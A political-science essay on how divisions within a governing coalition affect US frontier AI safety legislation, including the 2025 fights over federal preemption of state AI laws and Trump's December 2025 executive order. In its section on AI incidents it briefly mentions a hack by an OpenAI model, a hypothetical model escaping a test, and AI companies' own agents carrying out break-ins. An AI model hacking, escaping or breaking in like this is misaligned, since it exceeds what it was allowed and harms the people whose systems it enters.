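William Riker, an American political scientist, studied how people on the losing side of a vote win by changing what the vote is about, which he called heresthetics. *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) begins with a committee of 11 that decides by majority, in which more than a thousand coalitions could win. If its members judge proposals by several standards at once, another majority can defeat almost any outcome, as in Tsebelis's example of the defence and social security budgets.

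One of Riker's examples is the question Abraham Lincoln put to Stephen Douglas in 1858 about slavery in new territories, which Douglas could not answer without driving away some of his own supporters. Another is the Constitutional Convention of 1787, which voted three times to have the national legislature elect the president. Opponents kept inventing alternatives until one won.

Suppose a chamber of 100 has a governing party with 45 pro-industry members and ten populists, and an opposition with 45 members. If a bill appears to be about regulating business, the governing party votes together and defeats it by 55 to 45. If its sponsors can present it as a way to protect children or states' rights, the populists vote with the opposition and it passes by the same margin.

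Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that she wanted Texas to remain a "light touch regulation state". She still campaigned against the federal ban on state AI laws because it would have undone a child-protection law that Texas had just passed. A single scale of regulatory strictness is therefore not enough, because it would have placed her with the pro-industry faction.

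Party leaders can use the same method against a safety bill by adding a provision that the populists like and the opposition can't accept. A special rule limiting amendments offers some protection. In *New dimensions*, Mackie (2009) objects to Riker more generally, arguing that democratic politics looks stable in practice. If new issues broke majorities as easily as Riker's theory implies, governing parties would lose control of the agenda far more often than they do.

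Groups that disagree about two subjects can also trade. The invented scores below show how such a trade might work. A positive number means that a group wants the change.

| Group | Federal preemption alone | Federal safety duties alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-industry faction | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Safety supporters | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| Populist faction | −3 | +1 | −2 |

Both the pro-industry faction and safety supporters gain from a package of preemption and safety duties, though each would reject the other's half alone. Leicht recommends roughly this exchange in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*. He argues that safety advocates and "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster, understand the technology in similar ways, and that both could soon lose influence within their own coalitions. A week later, he explained why both sides were hesitating. Safety advocates distrusted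 the technology companies' allies on the right and hoped those allies would soon fail politically, while the allies asked "why compromise, when we hold all the cards".

The populists in this example lose from the trade, but their growing strength may still help produce a law because it gives the other two groups a reason to settle early. Whether such a law would increase developers' duties overall depends on how strict the state laws it displaced were.

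People with very different motives can support the same rule without trading anything. In the standard example, from Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers supported the same laws because the closures removed their legal competition. The Cato Institute quotes Yandle's later conclusion that durable social regulation needs demand from "two distinctly different groups".

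Unions worried about jobs, religious conservatives and left-wing critics of large companies could form a similar alliance on AI. The comparison is imperfect, because Yandle's bootleggers profited from the rule, whereas most of AI's populist critics want one for moral or political reasons. The bootleggers and Baptists also wanted one simple law and never had to negotiate its wording. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, adds that which moral arguments succeed varies greatly between administrations. Under Trump, child protection and states' rights have probably persuaded more Republicans than catastrophic risk has.

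### Who makes this argument about AI

Commentators on right-wing populism began to predict a revolt in 2025. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) found prominent Trump supporters and Democrats voicing similar fears about jobs, children and loneliness. It quoted Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, who blamed the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on an adviser whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base". Schneier argues in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the dispute is better understood as populism against institutionalism. If so, party loyalty should be a poor guide to how members will vote on AI.

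Safety advocates who work with both parties are more hopeful. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards, told Woolf that AI had produced a "unique bipartisan activation of members across the aisle". He therefore expected Congress to pass meaningful protections, and cited the Take It Down Act of 2025, which aims to stop the spread of non-consensual deepfakes. The Act is weak evidence that division helps safety legislation, because it had wide support in both parties and Melania Trump's endorsement, so no faction had to defy its leaders.

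Hashim is more doubtful about the alliance. He calls safety a "very junior partner" in it, yet suspects that an alliance with populists is the only way to get existential risk onto the agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests this could happen if voters' worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance lead legislators to consider the more extreme dangers too.

Joe Allen, an AI critic who works with Bannon, made a different argument, telling Woolf that voters take their cues from politicians, so Republicans who criticize AI companies show other Republicans that it is acceptable to distrust those companies. If he is right, a few dissenters could eventually change the views of the pivotal members and also add their own votes to the opposition's.

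### Organisation, text and retaliation

Dissenters can do little with any of these methods unless they act together. *How intraparty organizations reshape Congress* (LegBranch, 2018), a review of Ruth Bloch Rubin's work, calls independent action "a recipe for futility" for any member who doesn't hold the deciding vote. Acting together is difficult partly because a change benefits every member who wants it, including those who took no risk to get it, so each has a reason to let someone else confront the leaders. In *Building the bloc*, Bloch Rubin argues that organised groups overcome this by rewarding members who cooperate and by adopting their own rules. The Freedom Caucus's rules, for example, commit its members to a position once 80 per cent of them support it.

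In *Party Factions and American Politics*, DiSalvo (2022) defines a faction by its consistent ideas, capacity to organise and durability, and counts 12 major ones between the Civil War and 2010. Factions get some of their power from threatening to challenge sitting members in primary elections. The Tea Party used this threat so effectively after 2010 that the prospect of a challenge was enough to change how Republicans behaved. But DiSalvo also finds that recent factions have increased polarisation and that none has become a real broker between the parties. This is a serious problem for a theory that relies on populist Republicans writing a law with Democrats.

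The populist campaign on AI is only partly organised. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* reports that conservative pressure led the White House to revise an executive order, and that Humans First, which its founders intended as a bipartisan coalition, had separated its left and right wings. Developments Today's *A new political bloc enters the AI regulation fight* describes a joint statement on testing frontier AI, whose signatories included Bannon, Amy Kremer of Humans First and a representative of the Future of Life Institute. Groups like these can lobby and threaten primary challenges, but they can't commit members of Congress to withhold their votes.

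A statement of concern is also much easier to sign than a bill. The Epstein bill made one simple demand, but a frontier AI bill has to specify which developers it covers, what they must test, who audits them and whether state laws survive, and each answer may drive away supporters. In 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt data centre construction. It combined AI safety with redistribution and electricity prices, and Hashim complained that it never defined "safe" or "effective". Few populist Republicans seem likely to sign a petition for it.

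Scholars and lobbyists disagree about how much dissenters have to fear. DiSalvo says that American party organisations cannot refuse to renominate members, so members can vote against their party at little risk. The American Subcontractors Association (2025) warns that signing a discharge petition can bring political retribution. Leader's Edge explains that leaders can watch the signatures arrive, and that late signers are the most exposed because early ones can claim they never expected the petition to succeed. The last three Republicans to sign the petition on union contracts did so on the same day, which may have spread the blame.

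Leaders can also bargain with a petition's sponsor. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, gathered 218 signatures in 2025 for a plan to let new parents vote by proxy, but then made a deal with Johnson that avoided a vote, according to The Spokesman-Review. Johnson and his deputy, Steve Scalise, responded to the rise in petitions by suggesting rules that would make them harder to use.

A president with a devoted following can punish dissenters more severely than a Speaker can. Two days after the Epstein petition reached 218 signatures, Trump withdrew his endorsement of Greene, who had quarrelled with him over several issues. A week later she announced that she would leave Congress. DiSalvo may be right about party organisations, but primary voters can punish dissenters when those organisations can't, and many of those voters follow Trump. The AI industry can also punish its critics. In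 2025 it pledged $200 million to political groups that would oppose them. This threat was less effective at first. Weigel found that the initial target, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, gained from the attack.

After Democrats take control of the House agenda in January 2027, they will no longer need Republican populists to force votes on safety bills. The populists' votes will matter most for overriding a veto, which will take 31 House Republicans even if Democrats stay united. Only four Republicans signed the petition on the Epstein files, and only seven signed the one on union contracts. A faction of that size could force a vote in 2026 but would be much too small to override a veto in 2027, unless other Republicans again joined it when they had to vote in public.

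## The case that existing law, public alarm and the executive matter more

A third view is that a split in a governing coalition may have no fixed effect on frontier AI safety law. The split preserves whatever law is already in force, strict or lax, and the chance of a new law depends more on how alarmed the public is and what the head of government will accept. This view draws on Tsebelis's theory, David Mayhew's research into Congress and studies of how disasters change what legislatures discuss.

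### When existing law stands between the factions

Suppose existing law stands at 4 on the scale of AI rules, perhaps because an earlier government required safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. The pro-industry faction, whose ideal is 2, accepts only laws between 0 and 4. The populist faction, whose ideal is 7, accepts only laws between 4 and 10. No change satisfies both, so neither a rollback nor a tightening passes. The factions block each other wherever existing law lies between 2 and 7.

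Outside that interval, a divided coalition can still move the law. If a panicked legislature had set the law at 9, the populists would accept anything between 5 and 9 and the pro-industry faction anything below 9. They could therefore agree to relax the law almost to 5. The table shows the law each kind of coalition would pass. Where it shows a range, the result depends on which faction writes the bill.

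| Existing law | Coalition united at 2 | Coalition united at 7 | Coalition split between 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2 to just under 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 (no change) |
| 9 | 2 | 7 | just over 5 to 7 |

A stalemate protects a law only if that law stays in force without further votes. The preemption that Trahan and Obernolte proposed, for example, would last three years. State laws could presumably apply again after that unless Congress extended the preemption, which a divided coalition might be unable to do. If a safety law had an expiry date, a stalemate would instead help its opponents, who would only have to wait for it to lapse.

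A law can also weaken while its text stays the same, which political scientists call policy drift. A law that requires tests for the dangers legislators knew about in 2026 may miss the dangers that later models bring, and a divided coalition may never agree on an update. AI models are improving so quickly that drift is a serious problem for anyone hoping stalemate will preserve a good law.

### What a united coalition would have done

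If existing law is at 4, a split coalition leaves the rules three points weaker than a coalition united at 7 would have made them, but two points stricter than one united at 2 would have. If existing law is at 1, a split leaves the rules at least four points weaker than the coalition at 7 would have made them, and no weaker than the one at 2 would have. Anyone who claims that division helps or hurts AI safety therefore has to say which united coalition they are comparing it with.

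Nobody can observe that alternative, but we can work out how likely it would have to be. Let π be the probability that the coalition, if united, would have been at 7 and not at 2. On average it would have passed a law at

2 + 5π.

A split that holds the law at 4 weakens it on average only if π is above 0.4. The threshold is at most 0.2 when existing law is at 1, and at least 0.6 when existing law is at 9. Supporters of strict rules therefore have more reason to welcome division when existing law is strict. This calculation treats every point on the scale as equally valuable. Someone who believes that only rules at 7 would prevent a catastrophe should prefer even a small chance of a united coalition at 7 to a guaranteed 4.

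Even a united Republican Party would probably have had almost no chance of passing frontier AI safety legislation in 2025 and 2026, because Trump opposed regulation. The chance is probably higher for a united Democratic Party, which won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, so equally deep disagreement among Democrats could reduce the odds of legislation more.

Whatever splits a party can also affect whether a law passes. Growing public fear of AI might pull some members of a pro-industry party towards stricter rules and also make a safety law more likely. A comparison across years would then show splits and new laws occurring together, even though fear had caused both. If heavy lobbying had split a party that favoured safety rules, the same comparison would make division seem to reduce the chance of a law.

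### Mayhew and his critics

Mayhew's 1991 book, *Divided We Govern*, is the best-known evidence that Congress's output depends less on party control than most political scientists had assumed. He listed 267 important laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1990, drawing on journalists' end-of-year reviews and policy specialists' later judgments. *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) reproduces his counts for each Congress, which add up to 115 laws in nine Congresses under unified government and 152 in 13 under divided government. The averages are close, at 12.8 and 11.7 laws per two-year Congress.

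Mayhew thought public mood mattered more than divided government, and treated 1961 to 1976 as a period when the public wanted an active government. The number of major laws passed differed much more between those years and the rest than between periods of unified and divided government.

| Average number of important laws per Congress | Unified government | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–76 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
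| Other years, 1947–90 | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| All years | 12.8 | 11.7 |

Democratic Congresses passed 22 important laws in 1969–70 and 22 more in 1973–74 under Republican presidents, as many as in Lyndon Johnson's busiest two years. The comparison is partly circular, though, because an activist mood is easiest to recognise after the laws have passed.

According to Smith (1992), in *Book Review*, Mayhew's other explanations included loose party discipline and members' interest in promoting laws that would help them win re-election. The American Prospect (1992) noted that 186 of the 267 laws passed with two-thirds support or bipartisan majorities. The unity of the governing party may therefore seldom have decided whether an important law passed.

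Smith objected that Mayhew had counted the laws that passed without comparing them with the bills that failed. Edwards and his co-authors later identified 519 potentially important bills that failed between 1947 and 1992 after the president had taken a position on them. They estimated 1.7 failures for every important law under unified government and about 2.5 under divided government. The increase came from bills the president opposed. Bills the president supported failed a little over half the time under both unified and divided government.

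Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, found that laws observers considered landmarks at the time were about 30 per cent rarer under divided government, while laws that only later specialists picked out were more common. Mayhew had counted the two groups together, which hid both patterns. A count of laws also ignores delay. James Sundquist, another critic, asked whether the Clean Air Act of 1990 was a success or a failure of the political system, since it followed a 13-year impasse.

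Mayhew therefore probably underestimated the effect of party control, but party control still seems to explain less than the historical period does. *Divided Government and Significant Legislation* (2017), which covers 1789 to 2010, associates unified control with one additional significant law per Congress in the nineteenth century and four in the twentieth, but finds that party control cannot explain the broad historical trends.

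These counts compare unified with divided government, so they are only indirect evidence about divided coalitions. The Democrats governed in eight of Mayhew's nine unified Congresses, and for most of the period they had a conservative Southern wing. Smith pointed out that advocates of strong party government want cohesive parties as well as unified control, and that Mayhew's evidence hardly bears on that combination. Mayhew's nearly equal averages could mean that party control makes little difference, or that splits inside the governing party cancelled out its advantage. The second reading would support Tsebelis.

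### After an AI incident

John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* explains why legislators can neglect an issue for years and then suddenly act on it. In his account, officials notice problems, specialists develop proposals, and elections and public opinion change the political climate, all largely independently of one another. A policy window opens when a crisis or political change gives advocates a chance to bring the three together. It soon closes, so they need a proposal ready.

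Kingdon's theory predicts that an AI incident will lead to a law only if legislators already have a workable bill and the political climate is favourable. In July 2026, a hack by an OpenAI model prompted a new House bill. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Subramanyam hoped to amend the FRONTIER Act instead and wanted the committee to take it up in September, Kelley reported. His approach looks more promising on Kingdon's account, since the opportunity to pass a law may be gone before the sponsors of a new bill have settled its details.

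Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, thinks Kingdon defined these crises, or focusing events, too broadly. Birkland (2018) prefers a narrower definition centred on sudden, unpredictable events. His *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a related article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda. They can also mobilise interest groups, which often try either to widen the debate or to contain it.

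Birkland's work therefore gives more reason to expect hearings than a law after an AI incident. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his research suggest that those hearings may not focus on prevention. Witnesses who testified to Congress about a particular earthquake talked mainly about disaster relief. Witnesses discussed the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards mainly when no specific earthquake was at issue. If AI follows the same pattern, legislators will spend the weeks after an incident on the damage and who should pay for it, and safety advocates may find them more receptive to prevention later.

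Many AI incidents also lack the visible damage of an oil spill. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about what counts as an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged near misses, while recent regulation tends to use narrower categories tied to harm. If a model escapes from a test without hurting anyone, safety advocates can call the escape a warning while the developer calls the test a success. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed several break-ins by their own agents, but Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

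The amount of public alarm needed to tighten the law depends on how strict the law already is. If the law is at 1 and alarm moves the pro-industry faction's ideal from 2 to 3, the strictest bill it would accept rises from 3 to 5. If the law is at 4, the same shift has no effect, because the faction still wants weaker rules than the current ones. Tightening becomes possible only when the faction's ideal passes 4. At 5, it would accept a law just under 6. A moderately strict law could therefore stay unchanged through several alarming incidents, and then one more might lead to a substantial reform.

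### Orders and vetoes

Edwards and his co-authors found that presidents stopped 94 per cent of the important bills they opposed under divided government and 92 per cent under unified government. The real figures are probably lower, because the researchers counted any bill a president signed as one he supported. A bill he signed under pressure, as Trump did with the Epstein files, would not count as a defeat. Even so, an American president's opposition is a greater obstacle to most bills than a handful of dissenters in Congress.

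An executive can also act without the legislature. Presidents have used orders to require or encourage safety tests of AI models, but a successor can cancel an order immediately, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's in January 2025. Orders that bind private companies need some basis in existing law, and courts may reject them.

Executive action can make a law less likely. If the strictness of existing law is 1, the two factions can agree on any bill up to 3. But if a voluntary agreement brings companies' actual conduct to 2, the pro-industry faction already has what it wants and will reject anything stricter. The populists then get only a promise that companies can break. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Johnson pledged "steady hands" but no legislation on the day in September 2026 that Trump signed a safety accord with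 AI executives.

A president who wants strict rules can take advantage of a split too. If an order sets the strictness of the rules at 4, a coalition whose factions want 2 and 7 can't agree to reverse it.

However, the executive isn't independent of the governing coalition. Conservative pressure led the White House to revise an executive order, which suggests that a populist faction may influence policy through the president even if it never wins a vote in Congress. The third view is weakest here because it treats the president's position as a separate cause, when divisions in the president's party may have helped produce it.

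### Where the three views disagree

If Tsebelis is right, a faction whose votes the leaders need can block a rollback of safety rules as easily as it can block a new safety law. Those who expect bargaining across party lines would reply that leaders can often find the votes elsewhere or offer the faction a concession. On the third view, blocking a rollback in the legislature achieves little if the executive can weaken the rules without new legislation.

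The three views differ more sharply on whether dissenters can pass a law. In the veto-player model, the most reluctant faction limits how strict the law can be. Under the cross-party argument, that limit no longer applies when dissenters and the opposition can force a vote. On the third view, dissenters will succeed mainly after an event has alarmed members well beyond their own faction, and only if the president signs the bill or Congress can override a veto. A frontier safety law that passed over the leaders' objections in a year without such an event would be good evidence for the cross-party argument.

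Populist dissenters also may not want frontier rules at all. Placing them at 7 on a single scale assumes that people who distrust AI companies also want tests for catastrophic risks. They may want strict rules on chatbots for children and care little about biological weapons. If so, they might help defeat federal preemption, and so preserve state safety laws, without voting for new duties on frontier developers.

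Parliamentary systems may differ because ministers usually control both the executive and the legislative agenda. British dissenters have no discharge petition, so under the cross-party argument they are less likely than American dissenters to pass a law. Tsebelis would expect the number of coalition partners whose agreement is needed to matter more than whether a country has a president. Evidence from France, which has both a president and a prime minister, suggests that the systems can differ less than they appear to. *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France* (Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues, 2012) found that unified governments in both countries passed a larger number of important laws than divided ones, but no more laws overall.

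## Can dissenters stop a rollback? The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congressional Republicans tried twice in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI and failed both times. President Trump then pursued the same aim without Congress. States were the main source of binding AI-specific rules in the United States, so these attempts are a direct test of whether a split in the governing coalition can stop a rollback.

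### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The bill passed 215 to 214, so one more Republican vote against it would have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and said afterwards that she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. If she had read it in time, leaders would probably have had to remove the ban or find another vote.

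Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule limits such bills to provisions that affect the budget, and a plain ban on state laws doesn't affect it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. The Texas Tribune reported that under his version, states could draw on a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years.

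This weakened the ban, since a state could keep its AI laws by refusing the money. It also gave opponents a new argument. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said a loophole put at risk all $42 billion of an existing programme to extend broadband to places without it. According to Reason, the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, accepted the provision after the committee specified that the condition wouldn't apply to the whole $42 billion. Cantwell still maintained that the ban put the broadband money at risk.

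The Texas Tribune named four Republican senators among the ban's firmest opponents: Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, Rand Paul of Kentucky, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Blackburn wanted to protect state laws on recording artists and on child sexual abuse material. Paul objected to federal overreach and thought states should be free to experiment. Hawley promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to remove the ban, with another bill if necessary.

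Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats. Catastrophic risk played a small part in the campaign. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, planned advertisements on conservative channels to remind viewers that conservative politicians, including Cruz, had warned about superhuman AI "going rogue".

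On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. It exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image or likeness, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, Axios reported. Critics saw this condition as a loophole that would expose the Tennessee laws Blackburn meant to protect, including the ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent.

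Blackburn withdrew from the agreement the next day. She joined Cantwell, Democrat Ed Markey and Maine Republican Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban entirely, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The Senate adopted it 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July, with Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting no.

### How many Republicans it took

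Republican opposition to the ban was much weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban after withdrawing his support for the compromise. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that, according to Cruz, Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the previous night. Once it failed, Republicans who favoured the ban had little reason to vote for it, because it was going to lose and their own governors opposed it.

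Republican senators were still voting as a party that night. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), a log of the night's business, records the result of the AI vote at 4:24 a.m. Thirteen minutes later, senators rejected a Democratic amendment on wind and solar power by 53 to 47, exactly along party lines.

If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, at least four of the 53 Republicans had to join them, since three would have produced only a 50–50 tie. Axios also put the number at four shortly before the vote. The Texas Tribune had named four determined opponents, and Collins was a fifth.

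Blackburn may therefore have been decisive. If she had kept to the agreement, Hawley, Paul and Johnson would have been one vote short of blocking it unless Collins or another Republican joined them. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out, according to WPLN, a Nashville public radio station. He had an interest in blaming the defeat on one senator's change of mind, but Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, also found that the compromise had momentum before she withdrew her support.

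If Cruz was right, some of the other opponents would have settled for a five-year ban. In that case, perhaps four or five Republican senators, and possibly fewer, were determined to stop any version. Most of the remaining Republicans who voted to remove the ban probably did so because the result was already clear.

The dissenters could also threaten the whole bill. Republicans could lose three of their 53 senators and still pass it with Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. The Washington Times (2025) reported that leaders still lacked the 50 votes they needed at six that morning, more than an hour after the AI vote. Removing the ban took away "a major sticking point" for some conservatives, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The bill passed 51 to 50.

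A compromise would then have had to pass the House again, where Greene and other members of the Freedom Caucus had spoken out against the ban, as Axios noted. Cruz had put the ban in a bill his party needed to pass, which would ordinarily have helped the ban become law. But with so few votes to spare, leaders had a reason to give up the ban to protect the bill. This supports the earlier argument that withholding votes is an effective way to remove an unwelcome provision.

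### One national standard or none

People who support safety rules can also favor preemption. A developer usually offers the same model throughout the country. If 50 legislatures define an incident differently, or set different deadlines for reporting one, the developer must either track every version or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If it follows the strictest rule, legislators in one large state make policy for people in other states who can't vote them out.

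Trump's later executive order made several of these arguments. It said that "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" was especially hard on start-ups, that some states were regulating beyond their borders, and that state laws against discrimination could force models to produce false results. Cruz wanted to stop states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation", according to talking points that Reason quoted.

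Industry groups also cited competition with China. Doug Kelly, who runs the American Edge Project, told The Texas Tribune that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down." Axios described his group as backed by Meta. If falling behind China is a serious danger, delays from conflicting state laws would harm safety as well as business.

The strength of these arguments depends on the law. Compliance costs burden small companies most when a law covers ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring or lending. Frontier safety laws mainly apply to a few very large developers, and publishing a safety framework costs them little compared with training a model. The argument about China would be more persuasive if its supporters could show how much state rules slow development. It is stronger against a law that delays model releases than against one that only requires reports.

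Opponents of the moratorium answered that states can try out rules before Congress adopts one for the whole country. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI called the states laboratories. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation said new problems would appear over ten years and state legislators would need to be able to respond to them.

The moratorium's main weakness was that it would have blocked state AI rules without setting a national standard to replace them. Mark Beall, who works on government affairs at the AI Policy Network, told The Texas Tribune that such a policy amounted to deciding to "prioritize innovation over everything else". John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, unintentionally illustrated the problem. He worried about the ban's effect on his own state's AI law, but also doubted that Congress could write federal rules that would keep up with the technology.

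Many opponents objected only to preemption that offered nothing in return. Blackburn said Congress couldn't stop states from protecting their citizens until it passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a privacy law. She was therefore open to replacing state laws with federal protections she valued. Such exchanges are hard to agree on, and a dispute over preemption had already helped stop a federal privacy bill in 2022.

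### The defence bill of late 2025

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, considered adding it to the annual defence authorisation bill, and Trump publicly urged Congress to act. Several prominent Republicans objected. Leaders dropped the idea in early December, and the defence bill became law without it.

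Neither chamber voted on the language, so nobody can count the Republicans who would have opposed it. Unlike July's bill, the defence bill wasn't a reconciliation bill, so the Senate's 60-vote threshold applied. Even a united Republican Party would have needed seven of the 47 Democrats.

It is less clear whether Democrats would have used those votes. Blocking the bill would have delayed military policy over an AI provision, and few members want to be blamed for that. Republican objections probably made it harder to pressure Democrats this way, because leaders couldn't present the dispute as Democratic obstruction. But unlike in July, stopping the provision didn't require a Republican split.

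### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It called for Congress to create a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told federal agencies to act against state laws until Congress did.

A president can't repeal a state law. Overriding one normally requires a federal statute, an agency regulation authorized by statute, or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president lacked authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order therefore relied on lawsuits, federal money and the powers of existing agencies.

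The executive order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy. The task force could argue that a law interfered with commerce between states, conflicted with federal regulations or was otherwise unlawful. The attorney general established it on 9 January in a memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026).

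The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access, as far as federal law allowed, to broadband programme funds left over for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Five months earlier, 99 senators had voted to remove a ban on the same kinds of state law that was also tied to money from the broadband programme.

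The order's most important instruction for frontier safety probably went to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), who was to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A weak standard could displace much of the content of state frontier safety laws if courts agreed that the FCC had the power to issue it. The order asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, for a narrower statement on state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

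Trump made some concessions to his party's dissenters. The order also commissioned a legislative proposal, which it said must not preempt otherwise lawful state protections for children or state rules on data centre infrastructure. Child safety had been one of Blackburn's main concerns in July, so the dissenters may have influenced what the administration asked Congress to do. However, the exemptions didn't apply to the task force.

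### What the order has done to state laws

Colorado's law on "algorithmic discrimination" was the only state law the order named. It required anyone developing or using algorithms for sensitive decisions, such as mortgage lending and hiring, to disclose certain information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department moved to join the suit, its first intervention in a case against a state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

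Colorado's attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to suspend it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, before any court had ruled on the law, Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

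Colorado is the clearest case of a state weakening its AI rules while the administration was challenging them, but Trump's order may not have been the main cause. Colorado legislators postponed the law in August 2025, months before he signed the order, because they couldn't agree on how to revise it. The federal lawsuit may have hurried them into passing a weaker law that they would have passed in some form anyway.

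Minnesota kept its ban on AI "nudification", which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in late July 2026, days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, finding that the balance of interests "weighs heavily in favor of the state" (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

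The ruling doesn't settle how much power the federal government has over state AI laws. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI's claim concerned freedom of speech, and the judge refused its request mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue and hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

Federal agencies have moved more slowly than Trump asked. The FTC's statement was due by 11 March 2026, but the commission didn't vote to seek comments on a draft until 1 July. Under the draft, a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still considered it uncertain whether the draft's theory or the task force would lead to a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

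Neither lawsuit involved a law that met the definition of a frontier safety law, and state frontier safety laws such as California's remained in force. The order may still have affected frontier safety, because a legislator who fears a federal lawsuit or the loss of broadband money may narrow a bill or never introduce it. A list of laws challenged in court would not show either effect.

### The White House's offer to Congress

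The administration published its legislative proposal on 20 March 2026. It contained more than two dozen recommendations but little detail on how to turn them into law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026). CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* emphasised that the recommendations bound neither Congress nor federal agencies. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the White House wanted Congress to displace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Similar wording had helped destroy the compromise between Cruz and Blackburn.

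But Blackburn had moved closer to the administration. Two days earlier she had released a draft bill, the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird judged that it generally reflected the White House's priorities, although it differed on copyright and developers' liability. It would also have repealed Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post.

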